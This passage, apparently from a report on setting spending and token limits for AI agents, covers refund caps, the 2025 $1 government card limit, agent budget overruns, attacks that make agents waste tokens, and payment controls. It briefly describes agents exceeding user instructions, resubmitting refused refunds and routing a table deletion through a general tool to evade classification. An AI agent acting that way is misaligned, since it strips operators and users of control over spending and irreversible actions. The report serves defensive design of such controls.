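chance that a refund passes without review = e^(−amount ÷ M)

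The chance that two refunds of a and b both pass is e^(−a/M) × e^(−b/M) = e^(−(a+b)/M), the same as for one refund of a + b. The table uses an average threshold of $500.

| Refunds | With a fixed cap of $100 | Chance that all pass with the random threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One of $80 | Passes | 85% |
| One of $400 | Goes to staff | 45% |
| Five of $80 | All pass | 45% |
| Fifty of $80 | All pass | 0.03% |

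The random threshold works even if the fifty refunds go to fifty accounts that the shop doesn't know are linked. A cumulative cap gives a firmer guarantee, but only for payments that the software adds together. The cost of reviews under the random threshold is also predictable, because their average number is never more than the total refunded divided by M. An agent that refunds $20,000 a quarter would need at most about 40 reviews on average, or $240 of staff time at $6 each. However, nearly half of all $400 refunds would go through without review, so the shop still needs a fixed per-action cap for large amounts.

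The agent must not get a second chance at the same refund. A $100 refund passes 82% of the time, but letting the agent resubmit it once after a refusal raises the chance to 97%. Once the program has sent a refund to staff, it should hold every later request on that order until they decide.

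## US government purchase cards and the $1 limit

US government employees can use a government purchase card to buy things below a set threshold and skip most procurement steps. For purchases above the threshold, they must follow the full procedure, usually with competing bids. The threshold is in effect a per-action cap on delegated spending. It is stricter than the $10,000 threshold for cash deposits, which triggers a report but doesn't block the deposit. In February 2025, the government cut the limit on many cards to $1.

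### Why the threshold is above zero

Congress created the "micro-purchase" threshold in 1994. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Misuse of Government Purchase Cards*, it started at $2,500 and rose to $3,000 in 2006 and $10,000 in 2017. A rule in the Federal Register (2025) raised it to $15,000, effective 1 October 2025. The threshold is now six times its original level, while consumer prices have roughly doubled.

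The General Services Administration (GSA) runs the card program, SmartPay. GSA's *Benefits of the Program* estimates that paying by card instead of written purchase order saves $70 in administrative costs per purchase, a total of $1.34 billion in fiscal year 2022. The full procedure is therefore worthwhile only if it saves more than $70, by preventing a bad purchase or getting a better price. The table shows the saving required on a purchase at each threshold.

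| Threshold | Year introduced | Saving needed to cover $70 |
|---|---|---|
| $2,500 | 1994 | 2.8% |
| $3,000 | 2006 | 2.3% |
| $10,000 | 2017 | 0.7% |
| $15,000 | 2025 | 0.5% |

The procedure would have to save 70% of the price of a $100 box of printer paper to cover its own $70 cost, so a threshold of zero makes no sense. The $15,000 threshold is harder to justify by this calculation, because a 2% discount on a $15,000 purchase would save $300. But larger purchases may need more paperwork than average, and the $70 doesn't include the cost of waiting.

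The $70 estimate is rough. GSA gave the same figure on a page archived in 2013, and wages and purchasing software have changed since then.

### What counts as an improper purchase

The government can compare the $70 with losses only if it knows how much money cardholders waste or steal. GAO's *Government Purchase Cards* (2017) found little evidence of potential fraud in small purchases but did find problems with documentation. Missing documents are much easier to count than losses, and the two measures can give very different impressions of the program.

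In September 2026, the Department of Transportation's inspector general published an audit of the department's purchase cards. According to Bureaucracy Times' *DOT Has a $123 Million Purchase-Card Problem. DOT Disputes the Math* (2026), employees made 384,527 card purchases worth $364.9 million over two years. Of 107 purchases in a statistical sample, 45 failed at least one required control. From this, the auditors estimated that purchases worth $123 million, or 34% of the spending, also failed at least one. The department preferred a figure of $281,000, the value of ten sampled purchases that broke the rules on competition.

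Neither figure measures losses. The higher one includes useful goods bought without a recorded approval, and the lower one covers only the sample, so it isn't an estimate for the whole department.

At $70 per purchase, the cards saved the department about $27 million over the two years. They would have cost more than they saved only if the full procedure would have prevented the waste of more than a fifth of the $123 million. For large purchases, though, the full procedure can easily save more than it costs. A cardholder at the department's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rented training simulators for $39,880 without asking several vendors for bids. A price 2% lower would have saved about $800.

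An agent's operator should likewise count wrong refunds separately from refunds with incomplete records. Otherwise the operator could respond to incomplete records by tightening a cap that was working well.

### How auditors find split purchases

Federal rules forbid employees from splitting a purchase to stay under a limit. Jackson Kelly's *GSA Releases Audit Report of its Purchase Card Program* gives the example of $5,000 of office furniture charged as two payments of $3,000 or less. Unlike splitting cash deposits to avoid a report, which is a crime, splitting a purchase breaks a purchasing rule.

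Auditors can look for split purchases by searching payment data. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, they searched for payments with the same date, merchant, card number and amount. According to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*, they found about 226,000 potential split purchases worth more than $560 million. These averaged about $2,500, but the threshold at the time was $10,000. Splitting a purchase just above the threshold in half would produce two payments of about $5,000, so many of the matches were probably ordinary repeat orders or attempts to stay under some lower limit.

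Checking individual purchases gives firmer evidence. FEDweek reports that auditors examined 130 purchases at one VA medical centre and found that 37 were splits. Of these, 23 avoided a $3,000 limit on supplies and 14 avoided a $2,500 limit on services. One cardholder bought 16 hospital bed cables for about $2,900 and made another purchase 22 minutes later.

Split purchases made up 28% of the purchases examined, but the auditors projected only about 100 improper purchases among the centre's 5,100, or 2%. The rate was presumably higher in the sample because the auditors had chosen suspicious purchases to examine. Similarly, an operator who estimates the agent's error rate only from refunds that software has flagged would overestimate it.

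A search for identical payments on the same day also misses purchases split over a longer period. The Department of Transportation's auditors found that an FAA cardholder had arranged for a vendor to bill a $24,591 purchase over several months, so that no payment exceeded the card's single-purchase limit. A rolling total for each supplier would catch this only if it covered several months.

### Splitting for convenience and splitting for theft

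Some employees split purchases because the approved way to buy is slow or no longer exists. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Potential Misuse of Purchase Cards* (2017) examined one regional network that bought restroom supplies under a contract. Cardholders did not split purchases under the contract, but after it expired they made 18 split purchases worth about $73,000. The network still needed the supplies, so a new contract would probably have done more to stop the splitting than stricter monitoring.

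Thieves can leave the same pattern in the payment data. The warning signs in a VA OIG fraud alert (2025) include repeated splits with one vendor, purchases at or just below the threshold, missing invoices, and goods that nobody adds to the inventory or uses. The last two better distinguish theft from convenience, because an employee who splits an order for real supplies can show that they arrived. In 2019, a VA employee in Houston pleaded guilty to conspiracy after using a government card to pay for fictitious goods and services.

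If a refund agent sends two $90 refunds for one $180 return, someone should therefore check whether the goods came back. If they did, the cap may be too low for ordinary returns. If they didn't, the shop may be dealing with fraud, which a higher cap would make worse.

### What happened when the limit fell to $1

On 21 February 2025, GSA (2025) announced that it had set a $1 limit on all its own cardholders' accounts. It had also asked the leaders of 15 other agencies to reduce their card limits and number of cards. Five days later, President Trump ordered a 30-day freeze on employees' cards across the government, as part of a campaign led by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) to cut spending.

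The order exempted disaster relief, law enforcement, the military and the border agencies, according to Fortune (2025). DOGE said about 24,000 cards had been deactivated. The freeze covered purchase and travel cards but not fleet cards, which pay for running government vehicles.

The military exemption did not cover the Pentagon's civilian staff. Phillips (2025) reported in *Pentagon clips civilian employees' credit cards in line with DOGE cuts* that the Defense Department cut the limits on their purchase and travel cards to $1 and told them to cancel future trips that had no exemption.

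Much of the disruption involved cheap items that expensive work depended on. According to Undark's *Federal Science Hamstrung by DOGE’s Credit Card Spending Limit* (2025), scientists at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration couldn't order equipment to repair ships and radars. Food and Drug Administration laboratories waited longer for basic supplies, and National Park Service employees cancelled trips to oversee maintenance. *DOGE’s $1 spending card limit touches everything* (Natanson, Davies and Lamothe, 2025) reported that the limit also affected rubbish collection in parks and liquid nitrogen supplies for military research.

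The freeze also created extra work. A laboratory technician told Mother Jones (2025) that some orders had to be cancelled because the card would stop working before the supplier charged it, and that the remaining cardholders, some with little experience of ordering, would have to place them again. Treasury lawyers lost access to the online court records they use to follow lawsuits because a frozen card paid for it, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Hot Air (2025).

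These accounts come mostly from affected employees during the first few weeks. They show what kinds of harm a very low limit causes, but none includes an estimate of the total cost. They also suggest that $70 per purchase underestimates the cost of a blocked payment. If a radar is out of service for a week because nobody can buy a $200 part, the main loss is the week of data.

### The case for the limit

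GSA called a $1 limit "a commonly used risk mitigation best practice" and said a new approval process would let mission-critical purchases go ahead in time. It also objected that much of the early press coverage relied on anonymous sources. Hot Air, which sympathised with the policy, thought DOGE had responded reasonably well to problems.

The Transportation auditors also found that some accounts had stayed active after employees left. Cutting an unused card's limit to $1 removes exposure with almost no downside, and a short freeze can show which cards nobody needs. An operator could do the same with the payment permissions of agents that have finished their work.

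The best argument for a $1 limit comes from GSA's own travel cards, which stay at $1 until the employee has an approved travel authorisation. GSA's inspector general counted this as an additional control, rated the travel card program low-risk and left it out of the audit plan for fiscal year 2026. The limit works here because employees usually know about a trip in advance, but they can't get approval ahead of time for unexpected purchases, such as repairs to a broken pump.

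Evidence that the limit saved money is much harder to find. GSA's announcement gave no estimate of savings, and a later GAO review of DOGE's work covers contracts, grants and leases, not cards. GSA's *Statistics and Reports* gives totals for all federal charge cards in fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025). The table compares them with GSA's totals for the year before.

| | Fiscal year 2024 | Fiscal year 2025 | Change |
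|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $39.7 billion | $39.4 billion | −1% |
| Average transaction | $441 | $480 | +9% |
| Number of transactions (total ÷ average) | 90 million | 82 million | −9% |
| Refunds earned by agencies | $506 million | $471 million | −7% |

Card spending hardly fell in the year that included the freeze. The number of transactions fell much more, so people may have combined small purchases, stopped making them or paid for them in other ways. Only purchases that agencies stopped making and did not need would count as savings. If a million of the missing transactions became written purchase orders, the extra paperwork would cost $70 million at GSA's rate. PaymentsJournal warned that the card curbs could cost more than they saved.

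### When exceptions replace the limit

The 30-day freeze expired on 28 March 2025, but GSA's *Guidance on the Charge Card Freeze* (2025) told agencies to keep reducing cards to the minimum they needed and to approve exceptions where necessary. At first, agencies had to report exceptions every Friday. From August, they reported monthly and included the number of cards with a limit above $1. The guidance stayed in force until January 2026.

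The $1 limit had become a default that employees needed permission to exceed to use their cards, so it was a poor guide to how much the government would let them spend. In October 2025, the micro-purchase threshold also rose, which let cardholders who had kept their spending authority make purchases up to 50% larger than before the freeze without the full procedure.

Bureaucracy Times' *Nineteen Officials Are Supposed to Watch $864 Million in Prosthetics Purchases* (2026) uses a report by the VA's inspector general to compare where the spending went in the year from April 2025 and in the 12 months before.

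| | Previous 12 months | April 2025 to March 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | 18,013 | 13,332 | −26% |
| Cardholders | 10,513 | 9,058 | −14% |
| Total charges | $6.17 billion | $6.45 billion | +5% |
| Average charges per card | $343,000 | $484,000 | +41% |

The inspector general linked the drop in the number of cards to the executive order. Spending did not fall with the number of cards, so a thief or careless employee could now do more damage with a single card unless the VA also lowered each card's limit. The inspector general said the concentration of spending on fewer cards did not indicate improper purchases but could make oversight harder.

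Oversight was already stretched at the VA, where 134 approving officials were responsible for more accounts than its policy allows. Nineteen of them, who oversaw prosthetics purchases, were responsible for 923,000 transactions in the year, or about 190 per official per working day. At two minutes per transaction, reviewing them all would take each official more than six hours a day. The cut in cards can't be the whole explanation, because the number of approving officials rose slightly over the same period.

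The reorganisation also disrupted other checks. The Social Security Administration submitted no reports on card misuse during fiscal year 2025 and caught up only in March 2026, while its inspector general was reviewing the program. The agency's card coordinator blamed the delay on changes made under the order, according to SSA OIG (2026).

An operator who cuts an agent's cap to almost zero after an incident will face similar pressure. Customers will complain, and staff will start granting exceptions. If each exception restores the old cap, the operator will soon have the original exposure again, plus a queue of approvals. Each exception should state an amount, a purpose and an end date, and the software should enforce all three. The operator should also track how many requests staff approve unchanged. If they approve 95 of every 100 that way, the default cap is probably too low for normal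 work, or the staff have stopped reading the requests. A second employee can check a sample of the approvals to find out which.

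## AI agents that overspent and the limits now sold for them

The government's $1 order lowered existing limits, but some popular tools for building AI agents had no spending limit at all. Developers usually build an agent on a framework, a ready-made program that sends requests to a language model and runs the tools the model chooses. The model's provider bills each request, or call, by the number of tokens the model reads and writes. An agent that repeats a failing step all night can therefore run up a large bill without buying anything.

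### A catalogue of budget overruns

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents 63 confirmed overruns of this kind from 2023 to April 2026. Khan started with well-known projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults. The 21 projects in the catalogue had either an option for limiting costs or a user report of runaway spending. Khan searched their fault reports for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 of the 167 candidates found. The rest of the 110 are 28 cases where maintainers admitted that a budget feature was missing or broken, 14 requests for such a feature, and five borderline cases.

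A second person labelled the reports without seeing Khan's labels. The two agreed closely on whether a report described a fixed fault, an unfixed fault, a maintainer's comment or a feature request, with a kappa score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The figure of 63 depends on a further judgement by Khan, who notes that an overrun can be hard to distinguish from a request for a new feature.

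Retry loops were the most common cause, accounting for 27 of the 110 reports. In another 22, the software miscounted costs or did not show them. Thirteen involved agents that re-sent a growing history with each call, 12 involved a missing or broken budget feature, and 11 involved several agents working in parallel. These counts are rough because the two raters often disagreed about the cause (kappa = 0.44).

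The largest loss was about $2,150, which one user spent unintentionally. Another user lost $235 in four days on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, when a routine for shortening long conversations kept repeating. A daily cap of $50 would have saved only about $35 of that, because the loss averaged about $59 a day. A cap has to be close to normal spending to catch gradual overspending. Other failures were much faster. In one, an image was entered into a request as text and took up 254,201 tokens, about 31 times as many as the model could accept.

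### Why the catalogue can't show how common overruns are

Khan chose the projects partly because they showed signs of the problem, and nobody knows how many agents ran on the same software without trouble. The catalogue also leaves out closed commercial products, and people who lose $3 probably don't report it. The yearly counts rose from 18 in 2023 to 52 in 2025, but agent use also grew, so the rise doesn't show that agents became more wasteful.

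As a check, Khan looked at 20 more projects chosen only for their popularity and found similar reports in 12 of them. This suggests the problem isn't confined to a few badly written projects, but it still gives no failure rate per agent or per task.

Khan also found no case in which anyone prevented an overrun before a user had paid for it. This is weak evidence against existing controls, because a collection of overruns is unlikely to include those that a control prevented. The catalogue is more useful as a list of failures to test for, which Knight's compliance staff lacked.

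### Checking after a call or before it

An agent can exceed its budget if the software adds up the cost after each call and stops only when the total reaches the limit. For example, an agent that has spent $9.80 of a $10 budget is still under the limit, so the software allows another call. If that call costs $1.50, the total rises to $11.30.

Khan gave an agent a budget of 2 cents and tested five existing controls on it while it kept retrying a failing step. Two tracked spending but checked it only after each call. The other three limited the number of steps, which some developers use as a substitute for a spending limit. All five let the agent overspend in all 30 runs. In a separate test with a budget of about half a cent, a step limit let the overspending reach about 14 times the budget because each step cost more than expected.

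Khan's own program never overspent, because it follows these steps for every call:

1. Estimate the most the call could cost.
2. Refuse the call if the estimate is larger than the remaining budget.
3. Otherwise, set that amount aside as a reserve and make the call.
4. When the provider reports the actual cost, charge it to the budget and release the rest of the reserve.

The money spent plus the money in reserve never exceeds the budget, so spending can't exceed the budget as long as no call costs more than its reserve. In the example, an agent with 20 cents left would have to stop before the $1.50 call.

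The 30 runs provide little more evidence than a single run would, because Khan had switched off the model's randomness and the runs were almost identical. But the program also stayed within budget in 160 runs with varying amounts of randomness, and it did not wrongly refuse any calls.

### What a reserve costs

Nobody knows in advance how long a model's answer will be, so a safe estimate is usually far too high. Khan tested three ways to make this estimate.

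| Method | Reserved for each $1 spent | Added delay per call |
|---|---|---|
| Default, based on the length of the request | $4 to $6 | Almost none |
| Adaptive version of the default | About $2.10 | Almost none |
| Ask the provider to count the tokens first | $1.00 to $1.10 | 0.9 to 1.7 seconds |

Over 5,190 calls, the default's mean reserve was 6.2 times the actual cost, while the median was 2.5 times. A minority of calls with very large reserves raised the mean, so it overstates the typical reserve.

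A company that runs 1,000 sessions a day at 50 cents each would reserve about $3,000 a day to cover $500 of spending. If it prepays its provider, the reserved money has to be in the account. If it pays afterwards, the reserve has no direct cost but can still block useful work. In one trial with a 5-cent budget, the program completed 22 of 40 tasks and refused the other 18, although it had spent only 4.04 cents.

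The effect of reserving more than a call costs depends mostly on how many calls run at once, because the software releases the unused part of a reserve as soon as the call ends. Suppose an agent makes 20 calls that cost 10 cents each and reserves 50 cents for each one. If it makes them one after another, it needs $2.40, which covers $1.90 for the first 19 calls and a 50-cent reserve for the last. If it makes all 20 at once, it needs $10. An operator who lets agents work in parallel should either raise the budget or improve the estimates.

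A refund agent mostly avoids this problem because the amount is known before the agent pays. The problem arises when an agent buys something without a fixed price, such as data billed by the minute or a hotel stay with extras.

### Sub-agents that share a budget

Agents often split a task among sub-agents that spend from the same budget, and these sub-agents can also overspend even if each one checks the budget before making a call. If three check at the same moment, there may be enough money left for any one call but not for all three, and all three go ahead before any spending is recorded.

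Khan reproduced this with three sub-agents whose calls cost 23 units each (a unit is a thousandth of a cent). The software had to reserve 31 units for each call in every version except the first.

| How the sub-agents shared the budget | Budget | Calls made | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One total, with no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 |
| One total, with a lock | 60 | 1 | 23 |
| Separate shares of 20 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
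| Separate shares of 33 | 100 | 3 | 69 |

A lock lets only one sub-agent at a time check the total and make its reservation. The group overspent in all 30 runs without the lock, but never overspent with the lock or with separate shares. In another test of Khan's method, with 60 runs of three sub-agents each, every group stayed within its total and every sub-agent stayed within its share.

The safe versions differed in how much work they completed. With the lock, only one of the three calls went ahead, although the budget could have covered two. The other sub-agents gave up when the software refused them. If they had waited for the first call to finish, 37 units would have been left, enough for one more reservation of 31. A short queue would therefore have doubled the work done at no extra risk. With shares of 20, no calls went ahead because each share was too small for a reservation.

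A shared total can also be unfair. When four sub-agents drew on one 5-cent budget, one made 11 calls and another made two. Separate shares prevent this, but one share may run out while another has money left, unless the software returns unused money to the main budget.

Khan wrote the program in Rust, a language that can reject the faulty version before it runs. Most agent frameworks use Python, which has no such protection, but an ordinary Python lock worked just as well in the experiment. An operator can check for the lock by sending ten simultaneous requests to an account with money for only one.

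### Costs that the software can't see

A reserve works only if the estimate is high enough and the reported cost is correct. Some models write hidden reasoning before they answer, and the provider charges for it. Khan puts this reasoning at 5 to 50 times the length of the visible answer. The agent's software can't predict how long it will be, so the best protection is the provider's own setting for limiting it.

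Providers also sometimes report too little usage, and Khan cites four bug reports about missing or wrong figures. In a simulation where the provider reported half of the true cost, 666 of 1,000 sessions overspent. When it reported a fifth, all of them did, by an average of 138% of the budget. Comparing the running total with the actual bill after every three calls reduced that average to 23%. An operator should similarly compare a refund agent's running total with the bank account, since a cap based on wrong records can fail without warning.

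### A token budget fitted to normal work

An outsider can also deliberately make an agent waste tokens, for example by filling a web page with junk or sending error messages with instructions to try again. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence that gives each part of a task a token budget based on normal runs. The tests used simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop, a telephone company and a bank, plus a few practice tasks.

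For each completed part of a normal run, they first work out the smallest starting budget that would have been enough:

budget needed = the highest value, over all calls, of (tokens already spent + reserve for the next call)

Suppose an agent makes three calls that use 10,000, 12,000 and 8,000 tokens, and must reserve 26,000, 28,000 and 24,000 tokens before them. Its total budget must be at least 26,000 tokens to start the first call, 38,000 to start the second (10,000 used + 28,000 reserved) and 46,000 to start the third (22,000 used + 24,000 reserved). The agent needs a budget of at least 46,000 tokens, although it uses only 30,000.

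The next step is to take the figure for the most demanding part of each training task and use the 95th percentile of these figures as a baseline. The baseline is then tested on tasks left out of the calculation and adjusted to cover about 95% of them. The final budget is 2% above the adjusted baseline or the reserve for the first call, whichever is larger. The agent receives this budget once, and starting again doesn't renew it.

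The method's adjustment requires at least 19 training tasks, but the practice tasks had only three, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers set the budget for those tasks. As described, the adjustment also fails if more than about one training task in twenty is unsuccessful. The agents failed at least half of the banking tasks in the final tests, so the researchers presumably repeated or selected their training runs.

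Within each type of business, every part of a task also gets roughly the same budget, based on the most demanding parts. This leaves plenty of unused budget in the easy parts for an attacker to exploit.

The table compares an agent with and without the defence, using the model Qwen3.8-Flash and the strongest version of each attack.

| Attack | Tokens per task without the defence | With the defence | Change in tasks completed |
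|---|---|---|---|
| One huge tool result | 912,800 | About 211,000 | −3 percentage points |
| Junk that stays in the conversation | 274,700 | 212,800 | −14 percentage points |
| Repeated false errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | +5 percentage points |

The defence reduced token use by 77%, 22.5% and 5%. In the test with the 22.5% reduction, the share of tasks completed also fell, from 57% to 43%, so the agent used slightly more tokens per completed task with the defence (about 495,000) than without it (about 482,000). In tests with no attack, the agent completed 76% of tasks with or without the defence, and the defence raised token use by 0.2%.

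Chen, Lyu and colleagues changed several things at once, including how much of the conversation the agent carries from one part of a task to the next, so some of the savings may not come from the budgets.

One part of the system was tested separately: a reserve of 10% of the tokens, which an agent that has run out can use for up to three more attempts from the last verified step. Without this reserve, the share of tasks completed during attacks fell from 58% to 21% for lasting junk, from 64% to 23% for huge results, and from 55% to 31% for false errors. Agents used less than 40% of the reserve on average. A small, separate allowance for finishing interrupted work therefore seems useful. It would also help the agent from the first section that pays for a flight and then reaches its cap before it can book the hotel.

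A budget fitted this way reflects how much an agent normally needs, not how much the business can afford to lose.

### The limits on sale in 2026

Several companies now sell spending limits for agents that buy things. Mercury, a financial technology company, launched virtual payment cards for agents in August. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026), a human creates the card, and the agent can use it without approval for each purchase. The card automatically declines any purchase outside the company's rules, and the agent can't raise its own limit. Ramp issues similar cards through Visa.

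Fireblocks holds digital currency for businesses and signs payments for their agents. Its documentation warns that the agent software has no built-in spending limit. A funded account pays whatever the seller asks unless the business has set a policy rule. Fireblocks enforces the rule on its own systems, so it still works if an attacker takes over the computer that runs the agent.

OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November, asks the user to approve every purchase, according to *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026). This amounts to a per-action cap of zero on unapproved spending.

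Walmart announced Agent Profiles in *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026). The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026) reports that Walmart plans to let customers choose between approving every purchase and setting a spending limit, and that Amazon blocks other companies' agents. EconoTimes' *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls* (2026) reports that the launch was expected within a month of the announcement on 21 October.

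The table also includes guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, on limiting what agents cost to run.

| Product or guidance | What the limit applies to | Who chooses the amount |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury Agent Cards | A budget, with permitted sellers and types of purchase | The company |
| Fireblocks policy rules | Each payment, the hourly or daily total, and permitted recipients | The company |
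| ChatGPT Wallet | Every purchase needs approval | No amount to choose |
| Walmart Agent Profiles | Every purchase needs approval, or the agent has a spending limit | The customer |
| AWS guidance | Cost per reasoning cycle, per task and per day | The company |

If a company sets no limit, the amount an agent can spend depends on the product. A new Stripe card allows $500 a day, ChatGPT Wallet allows no spending without approval, and an agent on Fireblocks can spend its whole balance.

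*APEX* (Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that lets agents pay for data through a simulated version of UPI, India's instant bank payment system. Before each payment, the software checks caps of $10 per request and $100 per day. In tests with the caps, total spending fell from $550 to $400, and the share of successful requests fell from 66.7% to 52.8%. The tests deliberately included overspending and forged payment tokens, so neither change shows how the caps would affect ordinary purchases.

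### How the sellers suggest choosing a number

Fireblocks gives the most specific advice. It suggests capping each payment at the size of one typical small purchase, for example one dollar-pegged coin or less. It recommends setting the hourly or daily cap to match the agent's "autonomous budget", but doesn't say how large that budget should be.

Fireblocks also recommends keeping the account balance small and topping it up on a schedule. The top-ups are the refill rate r in the formula b + rD, so if the company refills the account to $200 every day, a fault can cost $1,400 in a week. Fireblocks advises requiring two people to approve any change to the rules, which would have helped at Citigroup, where traders changed one of their own limits without approval.

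AWS's *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization* recommends automatic cut-offs for each cycle, task and day, but gives no method for choosing the amounts. It does suggest alert thresholds, at two and three standard deviations from normal use. If use followed a bell curve and the software checked it every five minutes, an agent working normally would exceed the lower threshold six or seven times a day and the higher one about once every two and a half days. Agents' costs often have a few very high values, so false alarms could be more frequent than this. Staff would soon stop reading the alerts at the lower threshold, much as Knight's staff ignored their emails.

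AWS also advises slowing an agent down before stopping it completely. This lowers r while a person investigates and lets ordinary work continue. It helps against a loop of small payments but not against a single large one.

None of this advice is based on the loss the company could absorb or the agent's own error rate, so the company has to supply both figures. The tools do make a limit easy to enforce once someone has chosen it.

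### Within the limit and still wrong

Wagman, a Harvard Kennedy School fellow and founder of Integria AI, argues that agents introduce a different kind of failure, in which a purchase is authorised and delivered but isn't what the user asked for. In Wagman's example, a family asks an agent to plan a holiday for up to $5,000. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It stays within the budget, and every seller delivers what the agent ordered.

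Companies face the same problem. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) points out that if a company approves a renewal with one supplier and the agent accepts a cheaper quote from another, the agent has exceeded its authority while saving money. A list of permitted suppliers would catch this, but not the hotel, which might have the right price and come from a permitted seller.

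Google's Agent Payments Protocol is meant to close part of this gap with mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user asked for and approved. Wagman considers mandates necessary but not sufficient, because a signature can't prove that the agent understood the request. Wagman wants them to include the user's priorities and when the agent should ask first, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me".

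That condition is useful because it limits the loss the user can't recover. Suppose the flights cost $1,800 and the hotel, which allows free cancellation, costs $2,400. If the family checks the bookings that evening, it can lose at most $1,800 of the $4,200 total. With a second cap of $300 on nonrefundable purchases, the agent would have to ask about the flights but could still book the hotel on its own. The family would probably notice the wrong weekend when asked to approve the flights, and it would have only that one request to answer.

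Wagman also argues that human approval of every purchase won't last, because an agent that always needs it only speeds up checkout. This is probably right for small purchases, but many companies don't consider even one person's approval enough for large ones. In a survey cited by PYMNTS, 57% of finance chiefs require two approvals or a confirming phone call for outgoing payments.

### Who pays when an agent exceeds its instructions

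The loss from the family's holiday could fall on the family, the company that made the AI model, the seller, the shopping platform or the payment firm. Wagman writes that no rule currently determines which of them bears it. OpenAI's terms preserve existing rights to dispute a card payment, but those rights don't clearly cover a purchase that the agent had permission to make and the seller delivered correctly.

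Banks can't easily settle the question either. They may see what an agent spent without seeing what the customer told it to do, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Credit and debit cards also give customers different grounds for a dispute. At the conference PYMNTS covered, an enforcement attorney from New York said AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

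Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, has said that businesses can't avoid responsibility by blaming their agents, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026). A shop whose agent refunds the wrong customer therefore shouldn't expect to pass on the cost. California is examining whether large banks unfairly shift losses to customers who give agents access to their accounts, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

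Wagman suggests asking who could prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Suppose 10,000 users lose a total of $20,000 a month to wrong bookings. If each user spent ten minutes a month checking bookings, and their time is valued at $20 an hour, the checking would cost about $33,000, more than the losses. If the AI provider could prevent most of the losses for $5,000 by making the agent confirm travel dates, the provider should bear the loss, because it would then have a reason to add that step. But if the user wrote only "next weekend" and the provider had no way to know which one, the user could have prevented the mistake at almost no cost by giving a date.

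Card companies once used a similar approach to speed up the switch to chip cards. They made whichever party had not adopted the chip pay for certain kinds of counterfeit fraud.

Until such a rule exists for agents, whoever sets a cap should assume that nobody else will cover the agent's losses. In the expected-loss formula, the share not recovered should be 100% for any purchase without a clear right to a refund. A family that would accept losing $300 shouldn't set a $5,000 limit in the hope that its bank will repay the difference.

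## Pricing each action against a risk budget

A cumulative cap counts every dollar the same. A $100 refund for goods already returned uses as much of a $500 daily cap as a $100 refund on an order flagged for fraud, although the second is far more likely to be a loss. In two papers from May 2026, Hao-Hsuan Chen, a risk management researcher at National Chengchi University in Taiwan, proposes a budget that counts risk instead of dollars. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* sets out the mathematics, and *Insuring Every Action* describes and tests a working program.

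The program assigns each action a reserve that should cover the extra loss the action might cause. It executes the action only if the reserve fits within the remaining budget. An agent with a budget of $500 can therefore take many low-risk actions or a few risky ones.

### What the program charges for

The program compares each action with a safe alternative, which the operator fixes in advance. The safe alternative to a payment is a draft that waits for approval, and the safe alternative to an email is a saved draft. Chen calls the difference in risk a toll:

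toll = risk of the action − risk of the safe alternative

The charge is never below zero, so an agent can't earn extra budget by lowering risk. The operator must choose the safe alternative before seeing the charge. Otherwise, someone could name a $390 payment as the safe alternative to a $400 payment, and the $400 payment would use almost none of the risk budget.

Risk here is not the average loss. Chen mainly uses the entropic risk measure, which gives extra weight to large losses:

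risk = (1 ÷ γ) × ln(average of e^(γ × loss))

The number γ sets how much extra weight large losses get. The table compares two refunds with the same expected loss.

| | Refund A | Refund B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is wrong | 10% | 1% |
| Loss if it is wrong | $400 | $4,000 |
| Expected loss | $40 | $40 |
| Risk with γ = 0.005 | $99 | $3,079 |
| Risk with γ = 0.0005 | $44 | $124 |

If the safe alternative always costs $10 in delay, the tolls with the higher γ are $89 and $3,069. The result depends heavily on γ, so an operator who copies someone else's γ may get a budget far too tight or too loose.

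Chen avoids a simple sequence of CVaR calculations because they can contradict each other. Unlike the entropic measure, CVaR can rank one action as riskier today even though it will rank the other as riskier tomorrow, whatever happens in between.

### Seven classes of action

In *Insuring Every Action*, the program sorts every action into one of seven classes. The class determines what happens if the reserve doesn't fit the budget.

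| Class | Example for a refund agent | If the budget is too small |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Look up an order | Runs anyway |
| Adding data | Save an internal note | Runs anyway |
| Small payment | Issue a coupon within a fixed cap | Runs anyway |
| Changing data | Update a customer's address | The program shows the change without making it |
| Destructive | Delete a customer's account for good | The program logs the proposal |
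| Large payment | Pay a refund above the cap | The program drafts it for human approval |
| External commitment | Send an email to a customer | The program asks a human and pauses the agent |

The first three classes need no reserve, because the operator has approved them in advance. The cap that separates small payments from large ones doesn't depend on the size of the budget, so a large refund still counts as large under a bigger budget. An action that fits two classes, such as a payment that also commits the shop to a supplier, counts as an external commitment, because the shop can't undo it alone.

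The program must classify an action by its effect, not the tool's name. In one of Chen's tests, a command to delete a database table went through a general-purpose tool. When the program treated this as an ordinary external commitment, the reserve was only 230, and the deletion went ahead under a budget of 500. When the program read the command, the reserve rose to 1,000, and the budget blocked the deletion.

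### Quote, bind and commit

The agent never holds the password to the payment account or the database. It can only propose actions, which go through three steps:

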